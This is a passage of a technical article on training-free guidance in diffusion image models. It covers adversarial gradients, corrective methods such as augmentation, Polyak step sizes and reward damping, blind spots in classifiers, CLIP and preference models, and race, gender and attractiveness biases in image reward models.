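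In classifier guidance, the classifier is trained on noisy images, so its output approximates an average of this kind. An off-the-shelf classifier isn't smoothed this way. The argument is only approximate, because a trained network may not match the average exactly and the usual classification loss has no upper bound unless one is imposed. Smoothing also protects less as the noise falls, so even a classifier trained on noisy images can give adversarial gradients late in sampling.

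To show the difference, the team removed the diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch" with each of several classifiers. The noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the bird, while the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. An adversarially trained classifier produced the most vivid pictures. Training on noise therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

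Rough gradients also slow the sampler down. A sampler follows a continuous path in finite steps, which is accurate only if the direction changes little within each step. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the combined denoising and guidance direction. Training-free guidance may therefore need more steps than classifier guidance to reach the same accuracy.

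### Random augmentation and a different step size

The team uses random augmentation to counter adversarial gradients. At each denoising step, they make several altered copies of the clean-image estimate by shifting or resizing it, adjusting its colours or cutting out patches. They compute the guidance gradient for each copy and average the results. A meaningless pattern that lowers the loss for one copy will often not lower it for another, while a recognisable bird lowers it for most copies.

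Plain noise, as in LGD, would require far too many copies, whereas augmentations need fewer because they vary the image in fewer ways. With ten augmented copies, the accumulated gradient of the same ResNet-50 began to show the bird's colour and shape. The ten copies raised the time per denoising step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the guidance network is much lighter than the diffusion model.

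For slow convergence, the team adapted the Polyak step size, a rule from optimisation theory. If g is the guidance gradient, the update is

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − η · (‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖ / ‖g‖²) · g

The length of this move is η · ‖ε_θ‖/‖g‖, so a weak gradient leads to a large move. The size of the predicted noise, ‖ε_θ‖, replaces the gap between the current loss and the best possible loss in the original Polyak rule.

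The new Polyak step size helped when the request differed greatly from what the diffusion model would have produced unguided. With 50 sampling steps, FreeDoM could not turn faces to the left when the unguided faces mostly looked right, but the version with the Polyak step size could. This failure can look like a blind spot because the image still resembles what the model would have produced without guidance. However, if the guidance network detects which way the face is turned, the loss will still be high at the end, whereas with a blind spot the loss falls.

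Shen and colleagues added both remedies to FreeDoM and tested the combination on a face generator with 1,000 segmentation maps, sketches and text descriptions. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
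| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The improvement in FID is more informative than the drop in distance, because adversarial gradients can lower the distance without improving the picture. The table does not separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of the step size.

On ImageNet, the team guided images with one CLIP network and scored them with a larger one, so that patterns specific to the guidance network would be less likely to raise the score. The combination reached a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, 25.7 for Universal Guidance, 25.1 for MPGD and 24.3 for LGD. FreeDoM and Universal Guidance sometimes produced badly shaped objects, and the team thinks adversarial gradients were the cause.

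But no method placed objects correctly when the prompt gave positions such as "left to" or "below". Shen and colleagues attribute this to CLIP. If they are right, both problems appear in the same experiment. Smoother gradients improved the shapes of objects that CLIP detects, but did not add the spatial relations that it detects poorly.

Shen and colleagues also analyse re-noising. Adding fresh noise to two different images makes them harder to distinguish, so each repetition should bring a guided image closer to the natural ones. They prove that each repetition multiplies the error by at most

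1 − 2Q(√β · B / (2√(1 − β)))

plus a small term for the sampler's finite steps. Here β is α_t/α_{t−1}, Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds z, and B is at least twice the length of the noisy image as a vector. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels with a variance of about 1 per number, B is about 890. With β = 0.98, Q then receives a value of about 3,100, and the factor is 1 to any practical precision. The proof therefore guarantees no measurable gain for real images, and the case for re-noising still depends on experiments.

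### Steadier and more robust gradients since 2024

Later work has tried to stabilise the gradients of ordinary classifiers. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise the label "female" in celebrity photographs. As noise was added to the photographs, the network's accuracy fell to chance before the noising process was a quarter complete. Giving it the clean-image estimate restored much of its accuracy, but its gradient still changed more between neighbouring noise levels than that of a classifier trained on noisy images.

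Their remedy is a moving average, which combines each new gradient g with the previous average ν:

ν_new = 0.99 · ν_old + 0.01 · g

The average starts at zero, so guidance is weak in the first steps, when the clean-image estimate is least reliable. On small CelebA images, this gave a lower FID against real photographs of the target class than the noise-trained classifier did.

The guidance classifier labelled more than 99 per cent of the guided images from a ready-made CelebA-HQ generator as female. Vaeth and colleagues note that male faces changed only slightly, towards what the classifier associates with women. The FID against real photographs of women fell by 7.5 points, so the images probably changed in a meaningful way on average. But because the same classifier guided and scored the images, the accuracy figure does not show whether an individual face gained an adversarial pattern or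 a real but narrow cue.

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on training-free guidance and found that 15 lacked a measure that could detect unrealistic images that a classifier still labels correctly. In their own bird test, they guided with one classifier and evaluated with another. They also computed what they call Child FID, which compares the guided images of a species with real photographs of that species.

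The evaluation classifier labelled about 26.6 per cent of images correctly both for a generator that predicts clean images and for one that predicts noise. The second generator's images were less realistic, with a Child FID of 38.1 compared with 32.9 for the first (lower is better).

Other researchers change the guidance network itself. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) guides image generation with an adversarially trained classifier. It relies on an earlier finding that the gradients of such classifiers change images in ways people recognise, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, from November 2026, still uses this approach.

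Adversarial training also works for networks that compare images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how often networks agreed with people about which of two pictures is more similar to a third. One CLIP network agreed 87.2 per cent of the time, but small deliberate changes to the pictures reduced this to 0.0 per cent. A version with adversarial training agreed 92.3 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures and 81.9 per cent on altered ones. This makes it a promising guidance network, although the test did not measure the quality of guided images.

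Large reward models, which score images by how much people would like them, are expensive to retrain in this way. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, instead smooth the reward r while using it. They replace the reward of an image with the lowest reward within a small distance ρ, which they approximate with a single step against the gradient:

r̃(x) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

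The generator then gains little from an isolated peak in the reward, because the reward is low nearby. They apply a similar step to the diffusion model's parameters. Their method fine-tunes the diffusion model, so it is not training-free, but like training-free guidance, it follows the gradient of a fixed network and can exploit the same weaknesses.

In one fine-tuning run, images for which a small change caused a large drop in reward also tended to score worse on two other reward models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Both quantities could have drifted as training went on, so the effect of smoothing the reward is better evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning with a method called AlignProp raised the reward it optimised from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered the score from another model, PickScore, from 20.55 to 20.21. Fine-tuning with the smoothed reward instead raised the two scores to 32.02 and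 21.53. These scores come from networks that may share weaknesses, and Kim and Sim describe their test with 17 human judges as too small to be conclusive.

### Errors in estimating the guidance

Guidance can also go wrong when the gradient is smooth. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study a case simple enough to solve exactly. The prior is Gaussian, and the loss is the squared distance to a target a, which they write as a reward of −‖x − a‖². This loss is smooth everywhere and depends on every feature of x.

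Many practical methods estimate the average in exact guidance from a few possible clean images, often only one. In the Gaussian case, the expected gradient from one sample equals the gradient that training-free guidance computes on the clean-image estimate, so the results for one sample also apply to training-free guidance.

For a single feature with prior variance s², let q = λs². Exact guidance moves the mean towards the target by a fraction 2q/(1 + 2q) of the distance and reduces the variance to s²/(1 + 2q). With the one-sample estimate, the fraction and the variance are instead

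√(πq) · e^{−q} · erfi(√q) and s² · e^{−2q}

where erfi(z) is (2/√π) times the integral of e^{u²} from 0 to z. The table gives the results for a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and a target of 2.

| λ | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Standard deviation, exact | Standard deviation, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 1.80 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

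Exact guidance stops short of the target because it balances the loss against the prior. The one-sample version overshoots the target once q exceeds about 0.85, and the variety of its outputs shrinks exponentially. At λ = 4.5 it produces practically the same value every time. With image generation, the results would all look alike and exaggerate the requested feature.

The exact gradient equals the one-sample gradient divided by 1 + 2λσ²_{1|t}, where σ²_{1|t} is the variance of the clean images still compatible with the noisy one. This variance is large early in sampling, so exact guidance is much weaker than one-sample guidance there. The one-pixel example near the start showed the same effect.

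A smaller constant λ does not correct the error. Running the one-sample version at λ = 0.80 matches the standard deviation of the exact result for λ = 2, which is 0.45, but gives a mean of 1.94 instead of 1.60. Shorter sampling steps do not correct it either, because although they average out the randomness of the individual samples, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the sampler then converges to the same biased result.

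The benefit of using k samples per step grows very slowly with k. The distance between the k-sample result and the one-sample result grows no faster than the square root of log k. Doubling that limit requires raising k to its fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. The estimate becomes exact with infinitely many samples, but getting close takes too much computation to be practical.

### Reward damping

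For a Gaussian prior with the same variance σ² in every direction, Dandapanthula and Boffi can remove the error without extra samples. They replace λ with a strength that changes during sampling:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λσ²_{1|t}), with σ²_{1|t} = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

In this formula, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. With σ = 1 and λ = 2, the strength starts at 0.4, reaches 0.67 halfway and ends at 2. Images do not have a single known variance, so the user chooses σ by trial and error. Setting σ to 0 restores constant guidance.

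The team tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue the picture was. For a prompt about a fox in a sweater, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of the fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and kept the fox orange. Another reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the picture. Ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle, while damped guidance kept the welder.

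In a test with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, the prompt asked for a miner in a scene split between above and below ground. Ordinary guidance did not follow this prompt, while damped guidance produced the split. These examples illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because the team generated only four images per setting, chose σ by hand and rescaled every gradient to the same length.

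### Distant alternatives and best-of-n

Suppose the prior consists of two well-separated groups of images, called modes, and only one of them fits the request. Exact guidance can draw the sampler towards a distant mode if the loss there is low enough. The one-sample gradient, however, depends only on images that the current noisy image is likely to become, and these usually belong to the nearest mode. The sampler then improves the image within that mode and rarely leaves it.

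Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example, with two equally likely modes and a reward that is flat within each mode but R higher in the right one. Exact guidance reaches the right mode with probability 1/(1 + e^{−λR}). Gradient guidance with any finite number of samples reaches it half the time, because a flat reward has no gradient. When they gave the reward a slope, gradient guidance favoured the right mode.

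Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem by generating n complete images and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the flat example it finds the right mode with probability 1 − 2^{−n}, which is 75 per cent for two images and 99.6 per cent for eight. A simulation gave 74.0 and 99.6 per cent. This probability does not depend on λ, so best-of-n does not reproduce the tilted distribution. If λR = 1, exact guidance would choose the right mode only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best of eight images.

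The team also used FLUX to generate a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the word was clearly readable. With one image per attempt, this probability averaged 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. When they kept the best of 16, all three were between 0.90 and 0.91. Most of the gain came from choosing among different starting noises, and guidance contributed little.

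### Testing the remedies on an ignored feature

None of these remedies adds information about a feature that the network ignores. Suppose identity and skin tone were uncorrelated in the earlier Gaussian example. At λ = 4.5 and a target of 2, damping corrects the mean identity from 2.36 to 1.80, but the tone stays at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the person in the reference photograph has a tone of −1, the average tone is wrong by 1 with or without damping.

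The two failures also have different effects in the example. Estimator bias makes the registered feature almost identical in every image, while an ignored feature that is independent of the registered one varies as much as it would without guidance.

Damping can still protect features that the loss leaves out. The brightness reward had no term for the welder, who stayed in the picture because the prompt included one and the gentler guidance did not override it. This works when the diffusion model already has the right information. With face guidance, the model's default skin tone may be wrong for the person in the reference, and damping will preserve it. Re-noising has the same limitation, since it moves the picture towards what the diffusion model would typically generate.

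Taking more sampling steps follows the same guidance more accurately, but it cannot add a feature that the guidance lacks. The Polyak rule multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so skin tone's share of the gradient stays the same, whether that share is zero or one per cent. If none of the gradients has a component along skin tone, their moving average has none either.

Best-of-n fails for a similar reason when it selects the candidate with the lowest guidance loss. If the embedding contains no information about skin tone and the prior produces dark-skinned faces 20 per cent of the time, the selected face will be dark-skinned 20 per cent of the time, whatever the value of n. Ten candidates would include at least one dark-skinned face 89 per cent of the time, so a person choosing by skin tone could pick one that often, but only by judging something the loss does not measure.

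If adding a change d to an image never affects the network's output, whatever the image, then smoothing with random noise cannot reveal that change. For every noise pattern ε, f(x + d + ε) = f(x + ε), so the averages are equal too. The same holds for the lowest reward in a neighbourhood, as Kim and Sim use it. But if two images share an output only by coincidence, their noisy versions can have different outputs, and smoothing can separate the two images. By the invariance result, guidance with a smoothed loss depends on the level sets of that loss, which can differ from those of the original.

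Adversarial training changes the network more deeply, and could remove some blind spots while adding others. The robust CLIP networks were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in every colour value. Slightly darkening all the skin in a photograph is one such change, so a network that resists all of them must respond only weakly to it. The difference between light and dark skin is usually much larger, so a robust network may still detect it. The CLIP paper also notes that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones, which could make skin texture harder to steer.

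### When augmentation changes the blind spot

Random augmentation is the main exception, because it can change which features affect the loss. If it shifts or enlarges the crop around a face, some copies will include more of the hair and neck. The recognition network then produces a gradient for pixels outside the usual crop, which would otherwise receive none. This gradient may be unreliable because the network learned from carefully aligned faces.

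Colour adjustments can have the opposite effect. Suppose skin tone v contributes 1 − e^{−v²/2} to the loss, where v = 0 is the reference's tone and the other available tone is v = 2. The wrong tone then raises the loss by 0.86. If the method averages the loss over augmentations that randomly shift the apparent tone with a standard deviation of 2, the wrong tone raises the loss by only 0.15. With λ = 5 and a prior that gives the right tone 20 per cent of the time, exact guidance would produce the right tone 95 per cent of the time without the colour shifts and 34 per cent with them.

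The size of this effect depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss were exactly quadratic in tone, random shifts would add the same amount to it for every tone, and the difference in loss between tones would not change. Shen and colleagues' pictures of birds suggest the opposite effect, since the bird's colour became visible after they added augmentation. Averaging can cancel meaningless patterns and reveal a colour to which the classifier responds strongly. They did not measure whether guided faces kept the right skin tone, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger for faces.

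Someone who wants to preserve skin tone can avoid the risk by leaving out the colour adjustments and keeping the shifts, resizing and cut-outs. Another option is to apply the same random colour adjustment to the reference and the clean-image estimate before comparing them. A difference in tone can then still contribute to the loss, provided that the network responds to tone.

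## Blind spots in classifiers, CLIP and preference models

A network can do well at its training task without registering features that the task does not require. In face recognition, these may include skin tone and some kinds of hair. Object classifiers can classify objects without using their overall shape, and CLIP can match images to captions without distinguishing left from right. Models of human preference have similar gaps, and they also reward features that nobody requested, such as an attractive face.

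### Object classifiers

An ImageNet classifier learns to choose one of 1,000 labels for a photograph, and it can use any evidence that separates the right label from the others. Fur, feathers or open water in the background can be enough. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested standard classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The classifiers mostly named the texture, while people named the shape.

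*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that BagNet, a classifier that uses only small patches of the image, does surprisingly well on ImageNet. BagNet scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so a patch's position hardly affects the result. Guidance with such a network would barely distinguish a bird with its head on its neck from one with its head on its tail, so the correct placement would have to come from the diffusion model's prior.

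A classifier of this kind can even give a higher score to an image with extra parts. Suppose it divides a picture of a bird into 100 patches. The 10 patches that show the head score 5 each, and the other 90 score 1 each, so the average is 1.4. If a second head replaces 10 of the other patches, the average rises to 1.8. If the guidance loss is minus this average, guidance with λ = 5 multiplies the prior ratio of two-headed to one-headed birds by e², or about 7. With λ = 20, the factor is about 3,000.

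A ResNet-50 combines information from the whole picture, so it may be more sensitive to layout than BagNet is. BagNet's accuracy shows only that ImageNet labels rarely depend on layout. None of the guidance experiments described so far included a count of legs or wings, and a few misshapen birds would not show that the ResNet-50 ignores layout, because adversarial gradients also produce misshapen objects.

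### What captions leave out

OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the web and their captions. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, another turns a text into an embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two. Training raises each image's score with its own caption relative to its scores with other images' captions. A photograph of a cat to the left of a dog is easy to match with its caption among thousands of unrelated ones without knowing which animal is on the left.

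A training caption probably doesn't mention where the objects are. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the two billion captions used to train OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1 per cent of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image, while 3.2 per cent contain the word "black". They explain this with a principle from linguistics, that people say only as much as the listener seems to need. Writing "a cat to the left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters.

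They then tested five sizes of OpenCLIP on photographs of two household objects. The models chose correctly among "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" 26 to 31 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The models did better at counting between 2 and 10 objects, with 43 to 64 per cent correct against 11 per cent for guessing, although the counting images came from OpenCLIP's own training data. Counts are also more common in the captions, at about 1.7 per cent. Across 32 models, more data and larger networks improved counting slowly but did not improve accuracy on position.

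OpenCLIP models scored below chance on negation. Each image came with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which was true. The models picked the true caption about 12 per cent of the time, because the "not" tends to have little effect on their scores and captions that name something visible score higher. Guidance with the prompt "a car that is not red" would therefore probably make the car redder.

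### Opposite prompts with almost the same target

In face guidance, two reference photographs with nearly the same embedding lead to similar pictures. The same happens with two prompts that have nearly the same CLIP embedding, even if their meanings are opposite.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured how far CLIP's representation of a caption moves when one detail changes. The old and new representations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 when a spatial relation was replaced, for example "on" with "beneath", and 0.943 when a colour was changed. If the final embeddings are as close as these representations, the guidance losses for the two prompts can differ, for any image, by at most the distance between the prompts' embeddings. That distance is √(2 × (1 − 0.992)) ≈ 0.13 for the relation and 0.34 for the colour. The actual difference is usually much smaller.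 For the relation, it would typically be about 0.006 if the image embedding pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions.

CLIP's text encoder processes the relation word. A simple classifier identified the new relation among 16 possibilities 99 per cent of the time from the internal state at that word, but only 13 per cent from the state that represents the whole caption. A classifier using only the caption's word counts scored 43 per cent. The captions were up to five sentences long. When CLIP was given only the edited sentence, it kept about half of the information in the word counts, compared with a fifth for the full caption, so the loss is probably smaller for short prompts.

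CLIP's image encoder also keeps spatial information that its score doesn't use. In *Readout Blindness* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues tested whether CLIP could tell left from right in photographs from Visual Genome, a large annotated collection. CLIP's score picked the correct caption 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They then read the objects' relative position from the same network without retraining it. Their method matches the words for the two objects to patches of the image, finds the centre of each object's patches, and subtracts one centre from the other. The sign of the difference gives the direction, which was correct 90 per cent of the time.

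CLIP's image features contain left and right even though its training captions rarely mention them, so the captions are only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues used the ordinary score, versions of CLIP fine-tuned to be more sensitive to word order and relations also stayed near chance on this test. Li and colleagues prove that a score which treats a caption as an unordered set of words cannot distinguish "the cat is left of the dog" from the reverse, however good the encoder. The proof does not cover CLIP's own score, because CLIP's text encoder responds to word order, but in practice CLIP did no better.

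These measurements support Shen and colleagues' view that CLIP caused guided images to ignore prompts such as "left to", although they thought all text-to-image models had the same limitation. Their generator might also have been at fault, since most ImageNet photographs show a single main object. But Bansal and colleagues guided an ImageNet generator with an object detector and placed objects in the requested boxes fairly well for at least one layout. A network that detects position can therefore steer such a generator, which makes CLIP the more likely cause.

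CLIP also confuses which object has which attribute. In an example from *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), a picture of a purple cube and a yellow sphere has a very high similarity to the text "a purple sphere". If such a picture already satisfies the guidance loss, guidance will do little to correct it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to the comparison between image and text, not to either encoder. Guidance towards a reference image instead of a text prompt might therefore keep colours on the right objects more often.

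### Newer image-text models

SigLIP 2, a newer two-encoder model like CLIP, is no better than CLIP at telling left from right. Vision-language models, which process the image and the question together, do much better. Li and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and by letting it write an answer.

| Score | Visual Genome, left/right | COCO photographs | Household objects, four choices |
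|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| CLIP | 49.6% | 45.3% | 27.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.6, probabilities | 74.8% | 88.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6, written answer | 89.7% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| CLIP, position read from patches | 90.5% | 92.3% | 31.6% |

The row for probabilities matters more for guidance than the row for written answers, because a probability changes smoothly with the image and so has a gradient. A written answer can only help to choose among finished images. Replacing CLIP with Qwen3.6 would therefore help considerably with position, but less than the model's written answers suggest. Reading positions from CLIP's patches works on two of the three tests and fails on the third, mostly because CLIP cannot locate the objects well enough.

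High accuracy can also come from the wording of the captions alone. Li and colleagues repeated their tests with unrelated images. On a test that swaps who does what to whom, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3 per cent with the matching images and 88.5 per cent with unrelated ones. Any part of a score that depends only on the caption is the same for every image, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. On the left/right test, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell to chance with unrelated images, so its result there does depend on the image.

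Counting has improved as well. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen2-VL, a public model from 2024, counted correctly 86 per cent of the time and judged position correctly 98 per cent of the time, but recognised the true negation only 56 per cent of the time. The gains may come partly from training data. When Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7 per cent.

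Position still causes errors in newer models. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, correctly answered 76 per cent of questions about "left of" and 83 per cent about "right of". Claude's weights are not public, so outside users could not compute its gradient. *Getting Space Right* (2026) finds that vision-language models struggle to tell which object is nearer and which hides another. It describes detectors with fixed rules as too rigid for complicated scenes.

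### What preference training adds and removes

Preference models predict which of several generated images people would choose. Well-known examples are PickScore, ImageReward and the several versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS). Developers usually build these models by further training CLIP or a newer vision-language model on people's choices.

This further training can make a network worse at checking the content of an image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tests preference models on pairs of natural captions, only one of which fits the image, so the image's beauty cannot decide the result. Popular models were unreliable on composition, position and number. HPSv3 did worse than the vision-language model it was built from.

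The annotators' instructions may help explain this. For HPSv2, annotators ranked images by quality and by fit to the prompt, with quality taking precedence. A model trained on those rankings can predict many of them without detecting whether objects are where the prompt places them. Training on pairs chosen to test spatial relations can help. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on more than 80,000 such pairs, and it judged spatial relations better than leading commercial models did.

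Preference models also give higher scores to images with features that the prompt does not mention, which is the opposite of a blind spot. Stronger guidance does not correct a blind spot, but it makes these unrequested features appear in nearly every image.

Attractiveness is one such feature. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality.

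The team then edited 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits and scored the results with five preference models. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of them, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. One edit can change several things about a face, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35.

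An experiment with ReNO shows how a preference model's bias can affect generated images. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and follows the gradient of a reward to adjust the starting noise. Training-free guidance instead corrects the image at every denoising step, but both methods use the same kind of gradient from an existing network. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and another network rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, twenty optimisation steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward raised this rating from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPS score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images now contradicted the prompt.

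### Race and gender in preference models

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to test whether preference models change a person's apparent race. They searched for starting noises that would make a generator produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" alone. They then optimised the noise with each reward. To classify the faces before and after optimisation, they compared them with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

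With HPS, 89.2 per cent of the people who were not white at the start appeared white at the end, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for plain CLIP. Faces that started as white nearly always stayed white. ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of women into men.

The starting noises were unusual, so almost any change to them might have moved the picture back towards the generator's typical doctor. To test whether direction mattered, the team also optimised the noises to lower the reward instead of raising it. People who were not white then mostly stayed that way, so simple drift is an unlikely explanation. The classification is a weaker point because it used CLIP's image encoder. HPS was developed from CLIP, so its gradient might exploit some weaknesses that the classifier shares, and human judgments of the faces would be a useful check.

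The scores show the same preference without any optimisation. The team compared matched pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of white people highest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so the bias does not depend on a flattering description. For prompts about occupations, pictures of men scored higher in jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and pictures of women in jobs that mostly women hold. Apparently, the reward models had learned what a typical worker in each job looks like and scored typical-looking pictures as better.

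PickScore's main fault was sexualisation. After optimisation with it, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone.

These biases could worsen the skin-tone errors of face-identity guidance if someone adds a preference model to the guidance loss to make the pictures look better. In the earlier example, the wrong skin tone added only 0.005 to the identity loss. If the preference model favours light skin by more than 0.005 on the same scale, the combined loss will push dark-skinned faces towards lighter skin, and the identity score will hardly change.

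### Rewards for checkable tasks

A reward can also measure something specific, such as whether the requested objects appear or whether a sign is spelled correctly. An image is less likely to score well on such a reward just by being attractive, but the reward leaves even more of the image unmeasured.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* while training the generator with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, receives rewards and adjusts its weights. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from a noisy image so that training can credit individual denoising steps. One reward was GenEval, which automatically checks whether the objects in the prompt are present and correctly arranged.

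Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone raised its score from 0.20 to 0.98. The pictures contained the requested objects, but backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, and similar structures recurred across pictures. Training on preference rewards instead led to repeated styles and colours. Training on both GenEval and HPS gave richer scenes, but the same faults returned with long enough training, so the team recommends stopping early. They show the damage to backgrounds in example pictures but do not measure it.

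A penalty for moving away from the original generator slowed the damage, but at equal reward the images had similar faults. This is surprising given a result that He, Ye and colleagues (2025) discuss in *GARDO*. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible trained generator samples from the tilted distribution, with λ = 1/β and the reward in place of minus the loss. A background that doesn't affect the reward should therefore keep its original odds.

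He and colleagues nevertheless show blurry backgrounds and visual artefacts after training with a reward for correctly written text. Either training had not reached the best possible generator, or the reward depended on the background. A reward with no term for backgrounds can still be higher for plain ones, because they make signs easier to read and objects easier to detect. The pictures do not show which explanation is correct.

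Under the penalty, images the original generator rarely produces stay rare even when they earn the same reward as common ones. To avoid this, He and colleagues replace the original generator in the penalty from time to time with a more recent version of the trained one. Training-free guidance has no equivalent to this step because it keeps its generator frozen.

Guidance, like training, gets no information about features the reward does not measure, and it also tends to exploit whatever makes the reward easier to obtain. The damage need not be as extensive, because guidance alters one image at a time and leaves the prior intact, whereas Liang and colleagues adjusted the generator's weights over 300 rounds, so its faults appear in every later image. They also reused the critic at sampling time, adding its gradient to each denoising step much as classifier guidance does. This raised the HPS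 score of a generator they had already trained, but a higher HPS score does not show whether backgrounds suffered.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using frozen generators. Given a prompt for a picture of a fly, an existing method called DNO optimised the noise to raise an aesthetic score, which is computed from the image alone, without the prompt. The resulting picture scored highly but no longer showed a fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost black images and lost the white cat in the prompt.

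DNO limits how much the noise can change, but even a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. MIRA instead penalises changes in the distribution of finished images, which keeps them closer to what the generator would have made from the prompt. Its images had lower aesthetic scores than DNO's, but people preferred them in about 80 per cent of direct comparisons.

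## How to find what a guidance loss misses

A network's accuracy at its own task reveals little about its blind spots. Bhatta and colleagues found, for example, that face recognition works about as well without colour. To find out whether a guidance loss can steer skin tone, one therefore has to test skin tone directly. Some tests need only the guidance network and a collection of photographs, so they can be run before generating any images.

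### Changing one feature in a photograph

The simplest test starts with a photograph x and a copy x′ that differs in one feature, such as the colour of the skin. The tester crops and aligns both as the guidance method will, then computes the distance between their embeddings:

D(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

Here cos is the cosine similarity. To interpret the result, the tester also needs the typical distance between two photographs of the same person and between photographs of different people. Suppose the change in skin tone gives a distance of 0.005, while two photographs of the same person are usually 0.4 apart and photographs of different people 1.0 apart. Ordinary differences in pose, light and expression affect the embedding 80 times as much as the change in skin tone.

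Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, ran a test of this kind on moles and other skin marks, which help people tell identical twins apart. They erased a mark below one twin's left eye from 12 photographs and compared the edited copies with the originals, using a 100-layer ArcFace network. The distance between each photograph and its edited copy was close to zero. Distances between different photographs of her were about the same whether or not both showed the mark. The result was the same for two more sets of twins, so a guidance loss built on this network would almost certainly have little effect on moles, leaving them to the diffusion model's prior.

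The team retrained a network without randomly mirroring the pictures, but it made no better use of the mark. They had suspected that mirroring, a common step in training, was partly responsible because it puts a mark sometimes on the left of the face and sometimes on the right.

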